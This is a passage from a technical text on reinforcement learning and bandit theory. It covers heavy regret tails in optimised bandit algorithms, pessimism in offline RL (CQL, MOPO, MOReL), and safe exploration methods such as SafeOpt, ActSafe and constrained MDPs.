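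It is hard to say what counts as a small enough loss. Even in the recoverable version, working out how long a run must be takes the calculation that a simple rule was supposed to avoid. A stricter way to apply the idea gives every hypothesis a list of safe actions and lets the agent take only actions that are on the lists of all remaining hypotheses. More actions may become available as observations rule out hypotheses. In the test problem with inspection, the agent can stay or inspect at first, and can try only after a good result. The method fails if no action is on every list, and it stalls if the safe actions reveal too little.

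### Rare large losses without traps

A bandit has no traps, because the agent can switch arms in any round, but the agent's regret can still be enormous in rare runs. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that this is unavoidable for algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem in a family must pull an inferior arm at least about $\log T / d$ times on average in $T$ rounds. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $d$ measures how quickly data reveal that the arm is inferior. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimised if it attains this lowest possible rate. Their two main examples are Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that sets its bounds using the KL divergence.

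For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the regret of every optimised algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ between a small power of $T$ and a constant share of $T$. The approximation ignores constants and other slowly changing factors. A loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so losses of every size contribute about equally to the average. Any heavier tail would push expected regret above its logarithmic rate.

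For example, suppose two arms have normal rewards with a variance of 1 and means that differ by 0.1. Over a million rounds, Fan and Glynn's formulas give a typical regret of about 276, with a standard deviation of about 105. But with a probability of very roughly one in a million, the agent spends most of the run on the worse arm, and its regret reaches tens of thousands. Because of such runs, average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to $T$, whereas the square of typical regret grows only like $(\log T)^2$.

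### How early bad luck causes the loss

The agent can make this mistake by overrating the worse arm or by underrating the best one. It keeps overrating the worse arm only if that arm gives unusually high rewards in nearly every round, and the probability of that falls exponentially with $T$. But a few bad rewards at the start are enough to make it underrate the best arm. It then rarely pulls that arm again, so it gets little data to correct the estimate. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the agent's estimates of the worse arms are almost always accurate, so the error must be in its estimate of the best arm.

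A short calculation shows where the $1/T$ comes from. Suppose rewards are normal with variance $\sigma^2$. In round $T$, the bonus for an arm with $n$ pulls is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 \log T / n}$. The agent ignores the best arm until then if the average of those $n$ pulls is too low by more than the bonus. Leaving out the gap between the arms, which matters less in longer runs, the probability of this is about

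$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma^2 \log T}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{T},$$

whatever $n$ is. Even a single freak reward can be enough.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the agent needs a longer run of bad luck. Suppose two arms have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If the better arm has failed in all of its first $k$ pulls, its KL-UCB index in round $t$ is $1 - t^{-1/k}$, which stays below 0.4 until about round $(1/0.6)^k$. Each further failure multiplies the wait before the agent tries the arm again by about 1.67. If the first 18 pulls all fail, the agent spends almost all of the first 9,800 rounds on the worse arm and misses nearly 2,000 successes. The lowest possible expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 23, but the chance of 18 failures in a row is only about 7 in 100 million.

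Here the agent's mistake is to abandon a good action, whereas in the test problem it is to take a dangerous one. The result is just as serious if the action it keeps taking is harmful. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, give the example of a clinical trial, where such a run would put many patients on the inferior treatment.

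### Which rewards avoid the heavy tail

In general, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls as $x^{-\kappa}$, where for the two best arms, with means $\mu_1 > \mu_2$,

$$\kappa = \inf_{z < \mu_2} \frac{d(z, \mu_1)}{d(z, \mu_2)}.$$

Here $z$ is the mean that the best arm misleadingly appears to have, and $d(z, \mu)$ is the KL divergence between reward distributions with means $z$ and $\mu$. Fan and Glynn prove that this result is exact for KL-UCB and that the tail is at least this heavy for other optimised algorithms, including Thompson sampling.

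The value of $\kappa$ is at least 1. For normal rewards, the ratio is $(\mu_1 - z)^2/(\mu_2 - z)^2$, which approaches 1 as $z$ becomes very low, so $\kappa = 1$. Fan and Glynn call such families discrimination equivalent, because data from a sufficiently bad arm distinguish it from the second-best arm almost as well as from the best. Continuous rewards generally have this property unless the probability of very low rewards falls off only exponentially.

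If the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, the tail is lighter. For rewards of 0 or 1,

$$\kappa = \frac{\log(1-\mu_1)}{\log(1-\mu_2)},$$

which is 1.79 for success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. It falls to 1.03 for rates of 0.41 and 0.40, but then each pull of the worse arm loses only a hundredth of a success on average.

Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to algorithms that assume much less about the rewards, using a generalised version of KL-UCB. They show that two broad classes are not discrimination equivalent. One contains all distributions between two known limits, and the other contains all distributions with a known bound on a moment higher than the first, such as the average squared reward. When rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, Panda and Agrawal find the exact exponent, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower limit. For the two broad classes, they prove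 only that the tail is no heavier than $1/x$. It may well be lighter, but they don't know by how much. They leave Thompson sampling to future work.

Bounded rewards alone don't guarantee a lighter tail. Fan and Glynn show that the $1/x$ tail also occurs with rewards between 0 and 1 if the algorithm assumes a narrow family of reward distributions based on the uniform. Under that assumption, a few rewards close to zero are very strong evidence that the arm is bad, so the agent stops choosing it sooner.

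### When the algorithm's assumptions are wrong

The tail becomes heavier if rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes. Suppose the algorithm is designed for normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. Repeating the short calculation above with the true variance gives a probability of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{2\sigma_0^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma^2 \log T}{n}\right) = T^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

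If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of a regret proportional to $T$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Expected regret then grows about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, not logarithmically as the algorithm was designed to ensure. Fan and Glynn prove this for KL-UCB and state that it also holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors. In their simulations of KL-UCB with true variances up to four times the assumed one, the exponents approached the predicted values.

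Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the algorithm uses the right variance. If each reward has a correlation of $\beta$ with the previous one from the same arm, the exponent for KL-UCB is at most $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, or one third when $\beta = 0.5$. Low rewards then tend to follow low rewards, so a few in a row are weaker evidence than the algorithm assumes.

### Trading average regret for lighter tails

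One remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn multiply the amount of exploration in KL-UCB by $1+b$, which makes $\kappa$ at least $1+b$ and multiplies expected regret by $1+b$. With $b = 1$, the chance of losing a constant share of $T$ falls from about $1/T$ to at most about $1/T^2$, and expected regret doubles. Any algorithm that guarantees this lighter tail throughout a family of problems must have at least the same increase in expected regret. The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. For normal rewards, expected regret stays logarithmic if the true variance is no more than $1+b$ times the assumed one.

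These tails still fall only as a power of $T$. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) calls a tail light only if the chance of a regret proportional to $T$ falls exponentially with some power of $T$. No algorithm whose expected regret is logarithmic on every problem has a light tail, so neither UCB nor Thompson sampling does. If the designer accepts an expected regret of about $T^\beta$ on each problem, the lowest achievable probability of a much larger regret is about $e^{-T^\beta}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $\beta = 1/2$ and 10,000 rounds, expected regret is on the order of 100 instead of 9, but the chance of a disastrous run falls from about $10^{-4}$ to about $10^{-43}$.

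That probability applies when the algorithm knows the length of the run. If it doesn't, the lowest achievable chance of a regret above $x$ is about $e^{-x^\beta}$. In a run of a million rounds with $\beta = 1/2$, the chance of a regret above 10,000 is about $e^{-1000}$ if the algorithm knows the length and $e^{-100}$ if it doesn't. The earlier *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) gives an explicit bound of the same type, in which the chance of a large regret $x$ with $K$ arms falls roughly exponentially in $x/\sqrt{KT}$.

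More exploration makes the agent less likely to abandon a good action, but it also makes the agent try bad actions more often. For rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 explores four times as much as the standard confidence bound requires, so its $\kappa$ is at least 4 by Fan and Glynn's formula. In the recoverable test problem, an agent that does not know that one try is enough makes 18 harmful tries with UCB1 and would make about five with the standard bound. UCB1's lighter tail therefore comes with about 13 more harmful tries, which lose another 1,300 points.

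## Pessimism: acting on the worst plausible hypothesis when the data are fixed

Offline learning reverses the case for optimism. That case rests on the claim that an optimistic agent is always either right or better informed, but an agent that will never revise its policy can't use better information. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained to pick the action with the highest estimated value also tends to pick untested actions that it overrates.

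### The lower confidence bound

A pessimistic agent ranks actions by a lower confidence bound (LCB), roughly the lowest average payoff that the data still allow. This is the UCB index with the sign of the bonus reversed:

$$\hat{\mu}(a) - b(a),$$

where $\hat{\mu}(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ in the dataset and $b(a)$ is the width of the confidence bound. For $n$ rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% width of $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$.

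Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 samples of action A and four of action B:

| Action | Samples | Average | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.61 |

Pessimism picks A, while optimism and greedy choice, which picks the option with the highest average without any adjustment, both pick B. For pessimism to pick B, the dataset would need 14 samples of B, all successes.

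If B's true average is 0.40, picking B loses 0.30 per pull. An online agent can learn this from new rewards and switch, but an offline agent's policy keeps picking B for as long as anyone uses it.

### What a pessimist can lose

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of any offline method into three terms. In a bandit, let $\hat{v}(a)$ be the score the agent gives action $a$, $\hat{a}$ the action it chooses and $a^*$ the best action. The loss $\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat{a})$ is then

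$$\underbrace{\hat{v}(\hat{a}) - \mu(\hat{a})}_{\text{overrating the choice}} + \underbrace{\mu(a^*) - \hat{v}(a^*)}_{\text{underrating the best}} + \underbrace{\hat{v}(a^*) - \hat{v}(\hat{a})}_{\text{zero or negative}}.$$

The last term can't be positive because the agent chooses the action with the highest score.

The main problem with greedy choice is that the agent tends to overrate the action it picks. Each action's sample average is correct in expectation, but the agent picks the action with the highest average, and that average tends to be too high. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. If 1,000 actions all have a true average of 0 and the dataset has one sample of each, with standard normal noise, the highest sample is about 3.2 on average.

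A pessimist scores each action $a$ as $\hat{\mu}(a) - b(a)$. If the confidence bounds hold, the score never exceeds the action's true average, so the overrating term is zero or negative. The best action's score is too low by at most $2b(a^*)$, so the loss is also at most $2b(a^*)$. If A is the best action in the example, the pessimist loses at most 0.08, however little data there is on the alternatives. If B is the best, the limit is 1.22, which is too large to guarantee anything. With more actions, the bounds must be wider to all hold at once, but only by a factor of about 1.8 for 1,000 actions.

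Optimism removes the first term of the earlier regret split, $(V^* - \tilde{V}) + (\tilde{V} - V)$, and pessimism removes the second. Under pessimism, the remaining first term is small if the dataset covers the best policy.

In an MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, the limit that Jin and colleagues prove is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_H\right],$$

where $b_h$ is the width of the bound for the state and action at step $h$. The average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would visit, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. If a dataset of $K$ episodes covers those states and actions well, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ in the linear MDPs that Jin and colleagues study in detail, where known features determine rewards and transitions.

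### Why greedy choice fails as options multiply

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset has 10,000 samples of it. The others succeed 1% of the time, and the dataset has one sample of each. About ten of them will have succeeded in their only sample, which gives them a perfect average. The first action will almost certainly have failed at least once, so a greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average, will take one of the bad actions and succeed 1% of the time instead of 99%.

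With ten bad actions, the chance that at least one has a perfect average is about 10%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 999 it is 99.996%. More data on the good action would not reduce these chances. Pessimism picks the good action because that action's lower bound is about 0.98, while the lower bound for an action with a single success is below zero.

These numbers are realistic in an MDP, where the agent chooses among whole policies, even if they look contrived for a bandit. Even twenty states with two actions each give about a million policies, and a typical dataset covers few of them.

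Buckman and colleagues prove a general version. If $f(x)$ is the true value of option $x$, $\hat{f}(x)$ is its estimate and $x^*$ is the best option, the loss from choosing the highest estimate is at most

$$\inf_x \left( \left[f(x^*) - f(x)\right] + \left[f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\right] \right) + \sup_x \left( \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \right).$$

The infimum is small if the agent doesn't underrate at least one good option much. The supremum is small only if the agent doesn't overrate any option much. An agent can therefore underrate most options without harm, but overrating a single one can ruin its choice. The theorem covers any estimate, including a learned reward model. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change the agent's choice, so the penalty has to be larger where the data are sparser.

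The tests used four simplified Atari games and datasets ranging from near-optimal to random play. Greedy choice did well on data from random play and badly on data from near-optimal play, which leaves most alternatives untested. Imitating the dataset worked better the closer the recorded play was to optimal. The pessimistic method generally did well on both kinds of data, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation, while greedy choice came close to optimal on datasets of mixed quality.

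### Where the algorithms put the penalty

Jin and colleagues put the penalty in value iteration. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each action, it adds the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts the penalty $b_h$. It then passes the highest result back to the previous step.

Pessimism subtracts a penalty at every step, so it can compound as optimism does, but the excess makes the agent too cautious rather than reckless. In the earlier example, the high road was worth 1 and the low road had 100 uncertain steps, whose separate bonuses added up to 2 when the right bonus was 0.2. Suppose the low road's expected value is 1.5. A pessimist who subtracts the right penalty of 0.2 values it at 1.3 and takes it. A pessimist who subtracts separate penalties totalling 2 values it at −0.5 and takes the high road.

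Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, puts the penalty in the training of the Q-function, the neural network that estimates the value of each action in each state. To the usual training loss it adds

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the agent is learning, $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that collected the data and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Training then pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the dataset. If the Q-function is a simple table, each update lowers the value of an action by

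$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

An action that the new policy takes 90% of the time and the old policy took 10% of the time gets a penalty of $8\alpha$. If there is only one other action, it gets a bonus of $0.9\alpha$. CQL can therefore overrate individual actions, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it doesn't overrate the policy as a whole if $\alpha$ is large enough. In their experiments, CQL often scored two to five times as high as earlier offline methods.

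This penalty depends on how often the old policy took an action, not on how uncertain the action's value is. If the old policy took a good action in 1% of a million records, the 10,000 samples are plenty to estimate its value. But a policy that always takes that action still has a penalty of $99\alpha$. Buckman and colleagues class CQL among methods that may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. However, Kumar and colleagues' theory allows $\alpha$ to shrink as the dataset grows, which would reduce the problem.

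Two other algorithms first learn a model of the world from the dataset and then train a policy inside that model. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, subtracts the penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error. If $u$ is never below the true error, every policy earns at least as much in the real world as in the penalised model. For that guarantee, $\lambda$ must grow with the largest possible reward or loss and with how far ahead the agent looks, so the stakes affect the choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to train controllers for real robots.

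*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) changes the model's transitions. It labels each state-action pair as known or unknown, and sends every unknown pair to a state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward forever. R-max does the opposite, assuming that unknown pairs lead to the maximum reward.

Apart from errors that shrink with more data and computation, the loss from MOReL is at most

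$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy meets something unknown. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 73 if $T$ is 100 steps and 1.3 if it is 500.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes MOReL, which uses truncation, from MOPO, which uses negative bonuses. Yu and colleagues prefer the softer penalty because the agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. But if the designer sets $\lambda$ lower than the theory requires, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off unknown regions as MOReL does, but with a reward of zero instead of a large negative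 one. That is pessimistic only if ordinary rewards are positive. In the test problem, it would make an untested action look exactly as good as staying.

### The case for greedy choice and optimism

Pessimism is not the best offline rule by every standard. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare bandit rules that choose the action with the highest value of

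$$\hat{\mu}(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of samples of action $a$. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives greedy choice and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three have nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction.

That worst case depends mainly on the action with the fewest samples. In the example with A and B, the 1,000 samples of A hardly improve the worst-case guarantee because B has only four. Pessimism picks A and loses 0.25 if B's true average is 0.95, while greedy choice and optimism pick B and lose 0.25 if it is 0.45.

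Pessimism works if the data cover at least one good action thoroughly. Optimism needs thorough data on all the bad actions, so that any action with few samples is a good one, and this condition is harder to meet. If five of ten actions are picked at random to have plenty of data, pessimism has a better regret bound than optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, one of them well covered, the figure is only 50%. In simulations too, pessimism was the best of the three rules on nearly all problems once there were many actions.

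No offline rule is close to the best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there is a problem on which its regret is arbitrarily many times that of some other reasonable rule. To compare pessimism, greedy choice and optimism, they divide each rule's regret on a problem by the smallest error achievable in estimating the best action's value. By this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, while greedy choice and optimism can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure gives less weight to losses on problems where the data reveal little about the best action, which is where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, not as proof that it is the right rule.

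The case for greedy choice, which here means taking the action with the highest posterior mean reward, is stronger if the agent has a reliable prior. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, measure the average loss over problems drawn from the prior and over the datasets those problems generate. Greedy choice minimises this average loss because it takes the action with the highest expected reward given each dataset.

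With a uniform prior over success rates, four successes out of four give B a posterior mean of 0.83 and an 83% chance of being better than A. By picking A, the pessimist gives up 0.13 in expected success rate.

The Bayesian version of greedy choice also picks the good action in the example with 1,000 actions. A single success gives a bad action a posterior mean of only 0.67, well below the good action's 0.99. The prior pulls estimates from small samples towards the middle, which gives some of the same protection as pessimism's penalty.

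*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) also reports a simulation in which greedy choice beats pessimism on average. The thesis uses pessimism for methods that reweight recorded rewards, whose estimates can vary widely. Aouali and colleagues note that a different Bayesian measure, which holds the dataset fixed, favours pessimism. Greedy choice still has the highest expected reward for each dataset, so pessimism's advantage under this measure presumably comes from seeking a small loss with high probability rather than a small average loss.

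### Why a pessimist never finds out

In the test problem, the worst plausible total is 0 for staying and −100 or lower for trying, so a pessimist always stays. In the trap version, this is also the Bayes-optimal choice. In the recoverable version with 10,000 rounds, staying gives up an expected gain of 405.

A pessimist doesn't inspect either, because if the action is harmful, using 1 point to inspect leaves it with a total of −1 instead of 0. With 10,000 rounds ahead, it turns down an expected gain of about 499 points to avoid losing 1.

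Since staying reveals nothing, the agent's beliefs never change. To remove "harmful" from the plausible set, it would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely under "harmless" as under "harmful", which would have to come from outside, for example from a mentor. Evidence only a little over five times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless" would stop an optimist from trying.

The same thing happens in an ordinary bandit. For the three arms with 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, 400 in 1,000 and 2 in 5, the lower bounds are about 0.56, 0.36 and −0.15. An online pessimist would keep pulling the first arm and, unless its average fell a long way, never learn whether the third is better. Pessimism is therefore mainly a rule for fixed data, where the agent cannot collect more data anyway.

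### What breaks the protection

Pessimism protects only against hypotheses in the plausible set, so the size of a loss matters only if its hypothesis is probable enough to be included. Suppose "harmful" has a probability of 0.5% and a harmful try loses a million points. With a threshold of 1%, the set contains only "harmless", so the pessimist tries. An agent that maximised expected reward in a single round would stay, because the expected value of trying is about −5,000. The two agents' choices are reversed if "harmful" has a probability of 2% and a loss of 10. The expected value of trying is then +0.78, but the pessimist stays because "harmful" is now in the set.

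The confidence bounds also have to be wide enough. In the example with A and B, halving both widths makes the pessimist pick B. Rare losses are a particular danger. Suppose an action normally gives 1 point but loses 10,000 once in 1,000 tries. Its true average is about −9, yet 1,000 records have a 37% chance of containing no loss. With no loss in the records, the lower bound is 0.96 if the designer assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about −386 if the designer uses the true range.

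Neural networks make the widths harder to estimate. Yu and colleagues prove their guarantee for an ideal error estimate, but in practice they use a heuristic based on the variance that their learned models predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual approach as training several models and measuring how much they disagree. If all the models make the same mistake about a situation missing from the data, they agree and the penalty is small. Buckman and colleagues object that this technique lacks a sound theoretical basis. Poor estimates can also make the agent too cautious. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour, although in theory good error estimates and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should ensure safe improvements.

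Finally, the dataset may contain no safe action. A pessimistic agent favours familiar actions, which is safe only if the recorded behaviour was safe. Suppose every record shows an action that loses 5 points per round, and no record shows stopping. If the agent considers it plausible that stopping would lose 100 points, it keeps taking the recorded action.

An agent can end up in this position even with a good dataset if its policy leads to states that the dataset lacks. Kumar and colleagues point out that offline Q-learning never evaluates such states during training, so the CQL penalty covers unfamiliar actions in familiar states. MOPO and MOReL also penalise unfamiliar states, which discourages the agent from entering them. But once the agent is in one, every action is unfamiliar, and the penalties give it little reason to prefer a safe one.

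## Safety constraints: optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

A pessimist turns down an inspection that would lose it only 1 point, because it counts that loss in the same total as the harm from trying. A designer can avoid this by measuring harm separately from reward. The agent can then be pessimistic about harm while staying optimistic about reward, where disappointment is acceptable.

### Two uses of the plausible set

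A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, f^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode, $f^*$ is the true hypothesis and $d$ is the limit. Since the agent doesn't know $f^*$, it can use its plausible set $\mathcal{M}$ twice:

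$$\max_\pi \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

The agent judges a policy's reward under the most favourable hypothesis and its cost under the most harmful one, and these can be different hypotheses. Suppose each harmful try in the test problem has a cost of 1 and the limit on cost is 0.1. The agent expects a reward of +1 from trying, because "harmless" is plausible, and a cost of 1, because "harmful" is also plausible. That cost is over the limit, so the agent is not allowed to try, however large the expected reward.

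The limit applies to an average, so it does not guarantee that every run stays below $d$, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If each collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 meets the limit, and will crash about ten times in 1,000 episodes.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

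An agent that may take only actions that are safe under every plausible hypothesis needs at least one such action to start with and a way to learn about other actions without taking them. In SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, each action has an unknown score that must stay above a threshold $h$. SafeOpt assumes that similar actions have similar scores, with the score changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. The agent models the scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that predicts untested values from nearby tested ones, with a margin of error.

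In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the score of each action.
2. It adds an action $x'$ to the safe set if $\ell(x) - L \cdot \text{distance}(x, x') \ge h$ for some action $x$ already in the set.
3. It lists the "expanders", the safe actions that would let it add something new if their scores were as high as $u(x)$.
4. It lists the possible best actions, those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
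5. It tests the most uncertain action on the two lists.

Pessimism determines which actions the agent may test, and optimism determines which of them are worth testing.

An agent controls a dial with settings from 0 to 10, and a setting is safe if its score is at least 0. The score changes by at most 1 per unit on the dial, and at first the agent knows only that setting 0 is safe. Without noise, if the agent observes a score of 2 there, it can infer that every setting up to 2 is safe. A score of 1.5 at setting 2 extends the safe set to 3.5, and a score of 1 at 3.5 extends it to 4.5. But if the true score falls to zero at setting 5 and stays negative until 6, the safe set will approach 5 without ever passing it. The agent will then never try setting 9, even if it has the highest score.

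Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best action the agent can reach safely, not with the best action overall. If the agent can measure scores only to within $\varepsilon$, it also can't get past a stretch of actions whose scores exceed the safety threshold by less than $\varepsilon$. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe actions and, after a finite number of rounds, finds one whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable score.

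The guarantee depends on $L$. If the designer wrongly sets $L$ to 0.5 in the dial example, the score of 1 at setting 3.5 appears to show that every setting up to 5.5 is safe, when some are not. An $L$ of 4 would be safe, but each extension would be only a quarter as long as with $L = 1$.

SafeOpt uses one function for both reward and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separates them and allows several constraints at once. It retains the guarantee that the safe set keeps growing until it can grow no further.

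### From safe actions to safe policies

In an MDP, a harmless state can still be a trap. A rover at the bottom of a crater, for example, may be undamaged but unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore requires that a state meet the safety threshold and that the agent be able to reach it and return from it safely. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies similar checks in environments where movement is partly random. Before the agent enters a state, these algorithms check that it can get back, whereas the regret theorems assume that it can always recover.

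ActSafe, from As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) in *ACTSAFE*, extends the safe set to whole policies. Let $P(\pi')$ be the highest expected cost of a safe policy $\pi'$ in any plausible model. The agent adds a new policy $\pi$ to the safe set if

$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d,$$

where $D$ limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and follows whichever safe policy should pass through the situations it is most uncertain about. Only then does it start to maximise reward within the safe set.

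With high probability, every policy that ActSafe uses respects the limit, and its final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one reachable in a given number of expansions. The proof assumes an initial safe policy, smooth costs and dynamics, normally distributed noise and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. The required number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

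The practical version of ActSafe for camera images weakens the safety guarantee. Its neural networks start from random weights, so the agent initially has no basis for judging any policy safe. Yarden As and colleagues let it gather data for 200,000 steps before the safety requirement begins, and suggest that this could happen under supervision. An agent without supervision or earlier data would face its greatest danger during those steps.

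### Harm during learning

Some algorithms with a "zero violation" guarantee still allow harm during learning. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define the total violation over $K$ episodes as

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[J_c(\pi_k, f^*) - d\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. Episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose the limit is 1, the first ten episodes have an expected cost of 10 each and the next 90 have none. The early excess is 90, the later episodes are 90 below the limit, and the total violation is zero. A stricter measure that adds up only the excesses would be 90.

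The algorithm of Liu and colleagues relies on this offsetting. It is optimistic about harm as well as reward, so it underestimates the harm from unfamiliar actions. To compensate, it uses a limit slightly below $d$. The excess harm from the underestimates grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, while the allowance from the lower limit grows like $K$ and eventually cancels it.

The zero-violation guarantee then applies to the policy the algorithm returns at the end, which picks one of the $K$ earlier policies at random and follows it. In the example, that policy has an expected cost of exactly 1, but one time in ten it follows an earlier policy with an expected cost of 10.

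With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, the same as for an MDP without a constraint. If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, it needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit. The stricter requirement therefore takes $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many episodes, or 10,000 times when $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.1$. Both figures match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but neither is a bound on the harm in any single episode of learning.

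A limit on total harm can make harm part of the best plan. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two arms that can be read as a clinical trial. One treatment helps half the patients and harms none, and the other helps and harms all of them. If the trial may harm 10% of 1,000 patients, the best plan gives 100 of them the harmful treatment. Chen and colleagues instead measure regret in each round by the lost reward or the excess risk, whichever is larger, so a benefit to one patient can't offset harm to another.

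### Sampling the reward but not the risk

An agent can apply posterior sampling to a safety constraint by drawing a risk as well as a reward for every arm, then choosing the best arm whose drawn risk is below the limit. Chen and colleagues show that this fails when the best safe arm lies exactly at the limit. Suppose both its true risk and the limit are 20%. After 10,000 pulls, the agent's estimate of the risk is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but about half of its draws are still above 20%, so it rejects the best arm about half the time, however much data it has. If the next-best arm is worse by 0.1, the agent loses about 500 points in 10,000 rounds.

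Drawing rewards at random doesn't cause this problem, because the agent compares arms with one another rather than with a fixed limit. Once the draws vary much less than the gap between two arms, the agent rarely picks the worse one. When an arm's true risk is exactly at the limit, there is no gap, so no amount of data makes the variation small in comparison. If the true risk were 19%, the agent would reject the arm in only about 0.5% of draws after 10,000 pulls. But the best action under a constraint is often at the limit, as when a higher dose is both more effective and more toxic.

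Posterior sampling also sometimes underestimates risk. Under a uniform prior, a fifth of the risks it draws for an untested arm will be below 20%, even if the arm's true risk is 90%.

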